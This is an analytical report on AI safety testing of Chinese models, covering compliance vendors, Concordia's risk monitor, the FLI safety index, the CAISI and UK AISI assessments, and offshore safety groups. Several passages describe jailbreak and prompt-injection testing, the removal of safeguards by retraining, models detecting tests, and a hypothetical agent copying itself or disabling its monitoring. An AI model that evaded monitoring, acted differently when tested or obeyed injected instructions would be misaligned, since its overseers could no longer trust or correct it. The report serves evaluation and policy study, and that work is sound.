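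BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was worth more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk is rightly sceptical. BotSmart gives the annual growth rate as 22.3 per cent, but growing from 89 to 242 billion yuan in four years would take about 28 per cent a year. The total also looks far too high for model testing. If 6,000 filings had each cost the full 80,000 yuan, they would have brought in 480 million yuan (about $67 million), roughly half of 1 per cent of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. Most of the 89 billion must come from something else, perhaps ordinary cybersecurity.

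Filing fees would not easily support deeper research either. A firm charging $11,000 a filing would need 23 clients a year to pay a small team of model testers ($250,000), before paying anyone to write the documents. A firm charging the lowest prices on Taobao would need 125 clients.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the closest China has to independent testing outside its universities. It started in late 2025 and was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the platform's first report. The report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

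Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure what a model knows or can do, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer system. Safety tests measure how often it refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks. Loss of control is harder to test directly, so Concordia uses honesty as an early warning sign, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. A Risk Index combines the two scores. A highly capable model that refuses few harmful requests is rated worst, while a weak model with poor safeguards may be less of a worry.

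The first report's main test results were:

| Test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Breaking into practice systems | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent; 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent |
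| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent; 25 per cent refused fewer than 40 per cent |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40 per cent of models scored above 80; 20 per cent scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30 per cent scored below 50 |

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low Risk Indices throughout, and only those two families always scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, the indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. The sharp rise in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, made by the American company xAI, so the results do not divide neatly by country. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about equally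 safe, so they made up most of the riskiest group.

These scores are a year old, and the models have become much stronger since. In the first report, the highest Risk Index on record had risen over the previous year in a range from 17 per cent for chemistry to 50 per cent for loss of control. The May 2026 update found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July. Concordia could check this by scoring one model under both versions and publishing both results.

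The monitor relies heavily on public tests, many of them American. Anyone who doubts a score can therefore repeat the test, and a second Chinese group could set up a rival monitor fairly cheaply. But developers can also see the questions, and if these end up in a model's training data, its score may improve even though its behaviour has not.

Concordia's relationship with Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, complicates its position. In November 2026 five people from Concordia and three from Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance to developers that release model weights. It uses Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then gave wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This does sound more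 careful than publishing the weights on the first day, but the praise is less convincing because Z.AI helped to write it.

Advising a developer does not make Concordia's test results wrong, and guidance that a developer helped to write may be more practical. If Z.AI's next model does badly in the monitor and Concordia reports this as promptly and plainly as it would for DeepSeek, there will be less reason to worry.

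### What outside tests miss

A tester who uses a public chatbot or a paid connection to a developer's servers sees only the service's answers. If the service refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Failing to get a dangerous answer also does not show that the model would never give one. Tse and colleagues explain that such tests give only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave.

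Testers who download a model's weights can run a much tougher test by retraining the model to remove its safeguards and then measuring what it can do without them, as a serious attacker would. This retraining often takes little effort. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Researchers have also recovered dangerous knowledge that some of the best methods were meant to make models forget, by retraining the models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

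Under the same guidance, developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, not by how it behaves on release. By that standard, a Risk Index that gives credit for refusals probably makes open-weight models look safer than they are. Concordia's first report found open and closed models roughly equal in safety, except that open models scored lower in biology. This may be true of the models as released, but it is much less likely to be true after an attacker has worked on them for a couple of days.

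Even a skilled tester cannot learn everything from a model's weights. They come without the training data, so an outsider cannot easily check whether the developer filtered out dangerous biology. Such filtering seems to be one of the more durable protections. The tester also cannot learn from the weights about the company's unreleased models or the abuse it has seen on its own service. With any kind of access, a good result may only mean that the model had detected the test, as in the Fudan experiments.

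Concordia also cannot download a model until everyone else can, and by then the developer cannot take it back. Outside testers can still warn hospitals and banks that use the model, but they can no longer stop criminals from getting it. To prevent harm, they would need access before release, as GLM-5.3's security partners had.

### Paying to pass

A company that pays a vendor for help with filing wants its product on the register, and the state has decided what the company must show to get it there. Testing for anything else, such as whether the model will help with weapons, would cost more and might produce a document showing that the company knew its model was dangerous. Many managers would rather not have such a document, and a vendor that insisted on writing one would probably lose the client to a cheaper competitor.

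The refund makes this worse, because a vendor that returns its fee if the regulator rejects the application has a financial reason to play down faults the regulator might miss. RealAI has a different conflict of interest, because it helped draft the generative AI standard and also offers to help customers meet it. The drafters probably wanted its expertise, but it has some interest in the rules staying complicated.

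No law yet requires Chinese developers to let outsiders test their models, and they face few consequences for ignoring outsiders' questions. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2026 safety grades, but neither did xAI or the French developer Mistral.

Financial auditing shows that a tester can take a client's money and still be useful. A listed company normally chooses and pays its auditor, but the law requires the audit, the auditor needs a licence, and investors read the published opinion. Professional rules generally forbid fees that depend on the result, so an auditor could not make the Taobao vendor's offer. These rules do not always work. In 2024 Chinese authorities fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months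 over its audits of the failed property developer Evergrande.

Unlike a financial auditor, an AI tester has no licence to lose if it overlooks a dangerous ability, and no equivalent of accounting standards for catastrophic risks. Competent testers might disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help with a pathogen, while auditors should broadly agree on how much cash a company has. Requiring developers to hire testers would therefore achieve little until someone also decides what the testers must look for and who may read their reports.

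### Whether demand will grow

AI agents are the best reason to expect more demand for serious testing. A list of forbidden words is little use when a model makes payments or operates other software. ChinaTalk expects the regulator to respond by making companies liable for the harm their agents do and leaving them to solve the technical problem. Executives who could go to prison over an agent's behaviour would want to hire evaluators who try hard to make it misbehave.

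New laws and standards could have the same effect. Chinese experts have drafted AI laws, which *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026. These drafts have no legal force, but even one article in a future law requiring outside tests of the most capable models could bring RealAI customers, as filing did for the sellers on Taobao. If officials moved loss of control from the national guidance into the filing standard, thousands of companies would have to buy tests for it or learn to run them themselves.

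Private customers could create demand for outside testing without a new law. An insurer that covered a logistics company against mistakes by its AI agents would want to know their error rate. A foreign bank choosing between two Chinese models could ask both developers for a report from an outside evaluator. Developers that want to sell abroad would then have a commercial reason to pay for tests that the Chinese regulator does not require.

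There are good reasons to doubt that private evaluators can fill the gap. Many Chinese companies build their products on an open-weight model whose developer has already been through the review, so each new product needs less checking. Regulators have shown little concern about leading models' poor scores on weapons-related tests. Insurers may exclude AI from their policies because that is easier than measuring the risk. Foreign banks may prefer a foreign tester. Anyone can also download a model's weights and use them without signing a contract, which removes a chance to ask for a test report.

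Tse and colleagues ask for third-party audits mainly when an open-weight model is more capable than the best closed ones. Few Chinese releases would meet this condition, since the most capable models are mostly closed. Developers could therefore follow the guidance and still rarely hire an auditor.

The government might also give the new work to its own institutes. If a law required outside tests, a ministry could accredit only CAICT. RealAI would then be left preparing companies for CAICT's test, much as the small vendors now prepare them for filing.

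Private testing in China will probably remain mostly compliance work until the filing standard changes. Even a large increase in demand would not necessarily give the public more information, because a private test normally belongs to the client. If China had many more firms like RealAI, Concordia and some professors could still be the only ones telling users which models are dangerous.

If the next edition of the filing standard still leaves out weapons and loss of control, vendors will have little reason to test for either. The important details in any AI law will be whether developers choose their own testers and whether those testers may publish their results. RealAI could help by disclosing what share of its revenue comes from testing for catastrophic risks, which it could do without naming customers. There would be stronger evidence that private evaluators can fill the gap if a commercial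 firm published a client's failing result and still had clients a year later.

Someone could also test the vendors, much as ChinaTalk's reporter tested the sellers on Taobao. They could retrain an open-weight model to answer every political question correctly but ignore instructions to stop in the middle of a task, then ask five vendors for a full safety assessment. If none of them noticed the fault, more demand would not help much until the vendors had better testers. If RealAI noticed it, then at least one Chinese firm can already do this work but lacks customers who want to know the results.

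## Foreign organisations as assessors of Chinese developers

Foreign assessors have no Chinese clients to lose and do not answer to a Chinese ministry, so they can name Chinese developers when they publish bad results. The Future of Life Institute grades companies mainly on what they have published, which penalises a company that keeps quiet, whatever it does in private. FAR.AI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the models themselves. Testing a downloaded model shows how it behaves but reveals little about the filtered service people in China use.

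### Grading companies on their documents

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. Each expert could decide which indicators mattered most. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

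No company did better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both a D-. DeepSeek failed with 0.47, but the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed.

| Area | Anthropic | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | D- |
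| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, the area that relies most on how models perform in outside tests. Zhipu and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta. The Chinese companies did much worse where the reviewers needed documents. For risk assessment, the staff looked for published tests of whether each company's main model could help someone make a biological weapon. They found none for DeepSeek or Alibaba, and no details for Zhipu.

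The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. A company with an F may have tested nothing, or may have tested a great deal and told only the regulator. The institute could mark "not disclosed" separately from "not done", but companies would then have less reason to publish anything.

Companies can fill in some of these gaps by answering the survey. Zhipu did, and some of its answers are better than its grade suggests. It has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model's risk is unacceptable, whereas OpenAI has no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company. Zhipu's safety team has more than ten technical staff, though they work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks rather than longer-term research.

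Two of Zhipu's other answers are less reassuring for a company that releases model weights. It said it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this, but a rollback doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded. Zhipu also said it had trained a model to be better at dangerous tasks to see how much harm it could do, but only in the category of deception and autonomy. OpenAI did this with its own open-weight model for biology and hacking, abilities that criminals would be more likely to want.

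### Testing the models

CAISI is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST has recently begun to call it CAISSI. It first assessed a Chinese developer in September 2025, finding that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

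CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn without the developer's help. The report is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with an OpenAI model from December 2025. In hacking, it matched a model that Anthropic had released in February. Zhipu had advertised GLM-5.2 as falling between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did much worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into its training data.

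The results for safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. While the model worked as an agent, the testers also tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none of the 31 publicly known attacks they used succeeded.

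CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They therefore presumably used a hosted version, and its set-up limited which tests they could run.

One was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

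The other test simulated an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though an attacker might need to succeed only once. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

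The exact scores warrant some caution because CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in its own report, but 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. The overall picture is firmer because UK AISI also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models in its own analysis, and estimated that it trailed the best of them in hacking by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

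FAR.AI found Chinese models the easiest to jailbreak, but Labenz points out in The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in jailbreak resistance. Concordia AI's risk monitor, which now covers 47 models, ranks the companies similarly.

METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before an AI agent fails half the time. In November 2025 it estimated this length at a little under an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, when OpenAI's best model could manage more than two hours. METR ran the Chinese model through an outside hosting company and warned that this might have lowered its score. The result is now a year old, so it is weak evidence about current Chinese models.

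### Model weights and filtered services

When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the American models as their developers offer them to the public, with any extra filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. CAISI warned that results from Zhipu's own service might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

This comparison is useful for judging the risk from attackers, who can run GLM-5.2 without Zhipu's filters. Attackers can also remove the model's training to refuse, which CAISI did not try. But the comparison cannot show whether Zhipu's app is less safe than ChatGPT. Labenz thinks American discussions of Chinese AI give too little attention to the difference between a model and a service.

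CAISI could measure the difference between Zhipu's bare model and its paid service by putting the same 30 hacking requests to the service and publishing both results. If the service refused nearly all of them and the bare model did not, Chinese users would be safer than the published scores suggest. That result would also show that much of the protection disappears when someone downloads the weights.

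### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define what level of risk from the company's models would be intolerable and what the company would do if it could not keep risks below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

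Several foreign organisations check whether companies have kept the promise. The Future of Life Institute uses compliance as an indicator, SaferAI in France rates the published frameworks, and METR keeps a list of them. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues reported that none of the Chinese signatories had complied. Zhipu confirmed in the 2026 survey that it still had not published a framework, and Labenz found that summer that Chinese signatories had not done so.

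As far as the public record shows, none of the three Chinese signatories had yet published a framework by early December 2026. Zhipu's nearest equivalent is the guidance on open-weight models that its staff wrote with Concordia AI in November. It is for developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to stopping if a model becomes too dangerous.

Non-Chinese companies have a better record. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, but Mistral has not. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first four have since weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A company can therefore formally keep its Seoul promise with a framework that it later weakens.

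In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese version of the commitments drawn up by CAICT's industry alliance. Elmgren and colleagues found it very similar to the Seoul text. CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it. A foreign assessor who tracked only the Seoul signatories would miss these promises, though it matters more whether the companies have kept them.

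### Whether the index is fair to Chinese companies

The index rewards some things that Western companies are more likely to do. Its indicators include publishing a whistleblower policy, signing an EU code of practice, and reporting to the G7, of which China is not a member. It also grades companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on support for its own campaign. However, a Chinese company did best on this indicator, as Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only one of the nine companies' heads to sign.

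In response to the complaint that it overlooks Chinese rules, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each area. The summary explains that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because regulators expect different things of them, and that technically voluntary standards can be binding in practice because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. The institute says Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

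This removes some of the unfairness, but the companies' grades for risk assessment are still poor. According to the summary for that area, no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks. The reviewers also cannot see the safety reports that companies file with the Cyberspace Administration, so they can read what the law requires of DeepSeek but not what it did to comply. On reporting serious incidents, for example, the evidence for all three Chinese companies is the same description of Chinese law.

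The Future of Life Institute also treats the three companies too much alike, giving Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same recommendations word for word. It tells each to publish a framework, do more than defer to regulators, and set up a channel for whistleblowers "even absent reported incidents". Yet reviewers in the same edition criticise Alibaba for retaliating against a whistleblower. The institute invites corrections by email, but it does not seem to have published one about a Chinese company.

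These faults affect the details of the index more than its main conclusion. A reviewer who ignored the criteria on the G7, the EU and whistleblowers would still find that none of the three companies had published a safety framework. Chinese executives could reasonably reply that setting such rules is the government's job, but then the government would need to publish what it requires on weapons and loss of control, and how each company performed.

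### A rival government as judge

Chinese developers have good reason to distrust CAISI. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which administers export controls and put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. CAISI's first DeepSeek assessment also covered cost and adoption, which matter to American companies competing with DeepSeek but do not show whether a model is dangerous. CAISI also presented censorship in DeepSeek's models as a possible risk to US national security.

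Politicians in Washington are openly trying to replace Chinese models. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The report's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations might not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave. It may be right, but this means that a good test result would not be enough to clear a Chinese developer of suspicion.

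CAISI's best defence is its published method. It used the settings that Zhipu recommended for GLM-5.2, including a special prompt for mathematics without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. It reproduced two of Zhipu's results to check its own set-up for mistakes. It also reported results favourable to Zhipu, such as the model's resistance to hijacking. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, but not the private tests of safeguards.

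Other testers provide a further check on CAISI's results. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the security company Irregular ran the same model itself and found strong technical ability in several kinds of hacking. Britain's results also support CAISI's, though Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral. Concordia's monitor is more persuasive, because national bias is an unlikely explanation if a Beijing organisation and a Californian one both find Chinese models easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

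CAISI and the British institute updated their Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August without explaining on the page what they had changed. A short note would have helped, especially because Chinese readers already have reason to doubt an American government tester.

### Whether Chinese developers responded

Chinese companies have mostly not answered the Future of Life Institute's questions. Five companies worldwide took part in its previous survey (Cumming, 2025, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*), and five did so in 2026. Zhipu has cooperated the most of the three Chinese companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recorded that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk. By June 2026 Zhipu said it had an internal plan for controlling very advanced AI but would not publish it because the field was changing so fast.

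Low grades have not obviously led Chinese developers to score better. Zhipu and DeepSeek each had a D overall in December 2025 and did worse in July 2026. All three Chinese companies also received lower governance grades in July than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

Zhipu changed how it released its next major model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August it warned that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published the model's ExploitBench score, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu had reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, which CAISI had tested on ExploitBench a month earlier. CAISI's report may have encouraged Zhipu to publish its own figures, but the company might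 have done so anyway because the new model was better at hacking.

Other Chinese companies took larger steps in the autumn. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page description of its Hy4 model that included outside tests for frontier risks, the first major Chinese AI company to do so. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few months after the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attacks.

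The index is unlikely to have caused all of this, because it does not grade Tencent or Moonshot. Thorbecke points to the debate abroad and to growing pressure in China, where officials have announced AI legislation and added loss of control to the national safety framework. Foreign assessors probably helped by showing what a serious test looks like. Their influence would be clearer if a Chinese company said it had fixed a particular fault because CAISI or FAR.AI had found it.

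### What access and trust would add

Foreign testers who wait until they can download a Chinese model are too late to stop its release, as is Concordia. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside evaluators had more than two weeks with its latest model before release, and that they could also test a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given METR or CAISI similar access.

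No Chinese developer is known to have let METR examine its internal systems, though American developers have. If an agent at Alibaba copied itself to another server or disabled its monitoring, testing a public Qwen model would not reveal the incident. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but not loss of control.

Trust may be harder to arrange than technical access. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI an unreleased model would be handing it to the government that restricts its supply of chips, and might have to explain itself to China's security services. METR is not part of the American government, but Chinese officials could still object to an American group seeing a company's internal records. The company would also want to know whether a court or a congressional committee could force METR to hand over those records.

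A first agreement could avoid most of these difficulties. Moonshot could let METR test a model in a room in Beijing a week before releasing its weights, without giving it access to training data or customer records. METR would agree to keep any dangerous details private but remain free to publish its conclusion. Moonshot would reveal little beyond what it was about to publish, and METR would have a week to give a warning that could still prevent harm.

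## Singapore and Hong Kong as offshore bases

Some people who want to work on AI safety in China have set up in Singapore or Hong Kong, where they can register a nonprofit without finding a government sponsor and take an American grant by ordinary bank transfer. They can also host Chinese and American researchers who struggle to visit each other's countries. AI companies go to Singapore for similar reasons. Chinese start-ups hope to escape their government's attention, and American firms want to hire foreigners without US visa trouble, according to Reuters' *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry* (2026).

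### Setting up

In both cities, founders usually choose a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders.

| | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| People required | At least one director who lives there, and a company secretary | At least two directors, who may live anywhere, and a local secretary |
| Time to register | Often a day or two, but up to two months if another agency reviews the application | Usually days |
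| Charity status | Separate application to the Commissioner of Charities | Separate application to the tax department under "Section 88", which commonly takes months |
| Short visits | No visa for Chinese citizens (30 days) or Americans (90 days) | No visa for Americans (90 days); mainland residents need a permit from the mainland police |
| Jobs for foreign or mainland researchers | Employment Pass, with a minimum salary of S$5,600 (about $4,400) a month | Work visa, plus the police permit for mainland residents |

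Opening a bank account can take longer than registering the company, because banks check foreign directors and donors carefully. Still, both steps together are much easier than registering a nonprofit in Beijing.

Singapore grants charity status only to organisations that mainly benefit people in Singapore. A group that tested Chinese models could make a good case that it qualifies, since the national AI programme has built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. The group could also accept foreign grants without charity status.

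### Groups in Singapore

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) is the best-established of the new groups. It is a nonprofit with a shared office, based on the same idea as Constellation in Berkeley. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, also works for an Oxford research group and was once a product lead at ByteDance in Singapore and Beijing, according to SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025). At SASH's launch party, members from FAR.AI, Apart Research and Truthful AI described their work to about 110 people.

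The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) ran its first research fellowship from 21 September to 4 December 2026. It offered fellows housing, S$5,000 a month and up to $30,000 of computing per project, according to its announcement, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*. The mentors included researchers from Tsinghua, Fudan, Concordia AI, Oxford and FAR.AI. Few other programmes give young researchers advisers from both Beijing and Berkeley. The fellowship ended too recently for its research to be judged.

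FAR.AI opened a Singapore office in July 2026, its first outside the United States. According to *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), it will work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's digital regulator, on measuring how persuasive chatbots are. It also works with the national cybersecurity agency on AI agents. The announcement does not mention China, although FAR.AI has tested Chinese models' resistance to jailbreaks.

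Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its Singapore project manager, Jonathan Lee, previously worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government, according to Concordia's *AI Governance in Singapore*. Lee co-wrote Concordia's *State of AI Safety in Singapore* (published in July 2025 and since updated), which argues that a small country can influence safety norms without building frontier models.

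Much of Concordia AI's other work in Singapore introduces Chinese and foreign experts to each other. Concordia reported that in December 2024 it held a closed workshop on safety testing with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation for more than 20 people from over six countries. The programme for its January 2026 event, *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, included Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework. However, SCAI, the Singapore government's AI conference, lists Concordia under China, so its hosts do not regard it as a Singaporean organisation despite its second office there.

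AI Governance Exchange was a more direct attempt to move work on China offshore. Its founders, Sarah Sun and Jeffery Wang, wrote a newsletter on Chinese AI. Sun is a former machine-learning engineer, and Wang was a policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing. They wanted to explain Chinese politics to Western safety groups and help Chinese developers write safety frameworks. In an earlier version of their appeal, they said they were not working from China because the government tightly controls nonprofits there.

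In the 2025 appeal *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, Sun estimated that the founders needed about $5,000 to set up in Singapore. This included $2,000 for legal work and $1,500 for a nominee local director, with the rest for bookkeeping, a secretary, an audit and a virtual office. They raised $12,365 towards a goal of $20,000, enough to register but not to pay themselves for long. They were living on savings when they wrote the appeal, and it is unclear whether they ever incorporated.

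Despite its broader name, AI Safety Asia starts with Southeast Asia, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists it in Manila. The foundation Luminate committed $110,000 to its work for 12 months through the nonprofit DotAsia, according to Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation*. AI Safety Asia later asked for $60,000, half of it for staff and contractors, to hold a summit session and follow up with governments. This work may be useful, but it has little to do with how Chinese developers behave.

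Singapore's official AI safety institute does more testing than most of these groups. Part of it is based in a university centre with a S$50 million state grant, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. With its South Korean counterpart, it tested whether AI agents could complete office tasks without leaking data. The state funds the institute, so it is not independent in the way METR is.

### Groups in Hong Kong

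As on the mainland, much of Hong Kong's AI safety research happens in universities. The main independent group is AI Safety Hong Kong, whose volunteers have full-time jobs elsewhere. When they applied for funding on Manifund, they had paid for everything themselves. They asked for $20,000 to continue for a year, or $60,000 to rent a room, incorporate fully and apply for charity status. With $85,000 they would also hold a conference in mid-2027. Their monthly webinars usually attract more than 50 people, and some people cross the border from Shenzhen for their events. They are also helping to start a student group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The volunteers admit that they might remain "a small English-speaking bubble" with no effect on Chinese industry.

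The University of Hong Kong is developing a Global AI Governance Hub. The hub's *Mission* lists coordination between China and the United States as one of its aims, and says the hub plans to train policymakers from South, Southeast, West and Central Asia. The Hong Kong Institute for the Ethics of AI and the Life Sciences describes itself as an independent think tank founded in 2026, and has little public record so far.

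Of these groups, only Concordia and AI Governance Exchange were founded mainly to connect China with the rest of the world on AI safety. AI Safety Hong Kong wants to reach the mainland but has barely started, while SASH includes China in a wider international programme.

### The mainland's reach

An offshore group can download a Chinese model and test it without permission from Beijing. But if it pays a student in Hangzhou to run the tests, or holds a reading group in Shenzhen, it comes under China's overseas NGO law.

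China also has power over its citizens abroad, especially when they come home. Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop people leaving if they are suspected of breaking export or technology rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security", according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Pandey (2026) reported in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security* that the rules also apply to people involved in illegal activities overseas. The authorities do not always have to tell people they are banned, according to The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). Even before the new rules, Beijing had reportedly stopped some senior AI engineers from travelling.

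The danger would vary widely between employees. A recent Fudan graduate who tests published weights in Singapore uses nothing secret. A former DeepSeek engineer who knows how the company trains its models would face much more danger, even when running the same tests. Both might hesitate to publish embarrassing results just before going home for the Spring Festival.

A Singapore base can offer little protection to a business that China considers strategic, as the case of the AI agent company Manus shows. Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered the companies to reverse the sale, and by August Manus was operating independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore,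 concluded that "neutrality is not insulation". Beijing would have much less reason to intervene with a safety group, which would not be selling valuable technology to a large American company. But Kam thinks Beijing also regards scientists and engineers as carriers of technology, and a testing group would want to hire them.

### Hong Kong's security laws

Hong Kong used to be the obvious place for groups that could not work on the mainland. The national security law that Beijing imposed in June 2020 created offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, punishable by up to life in prison. The next year, the city's largest teachers' union disbanded and Amnesty International closed its offices there. The tax department also announced that charities would lose their charitable status if they supported activities contrary to national security.

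Hong Kong passed a second national security law in March 2024, which covers espionage, state secrets and "external interference". Its definition of a state secret can include information about China's economic or technological development. The government can also ban a local organisation, including a company, if it considers this necessary for national security.

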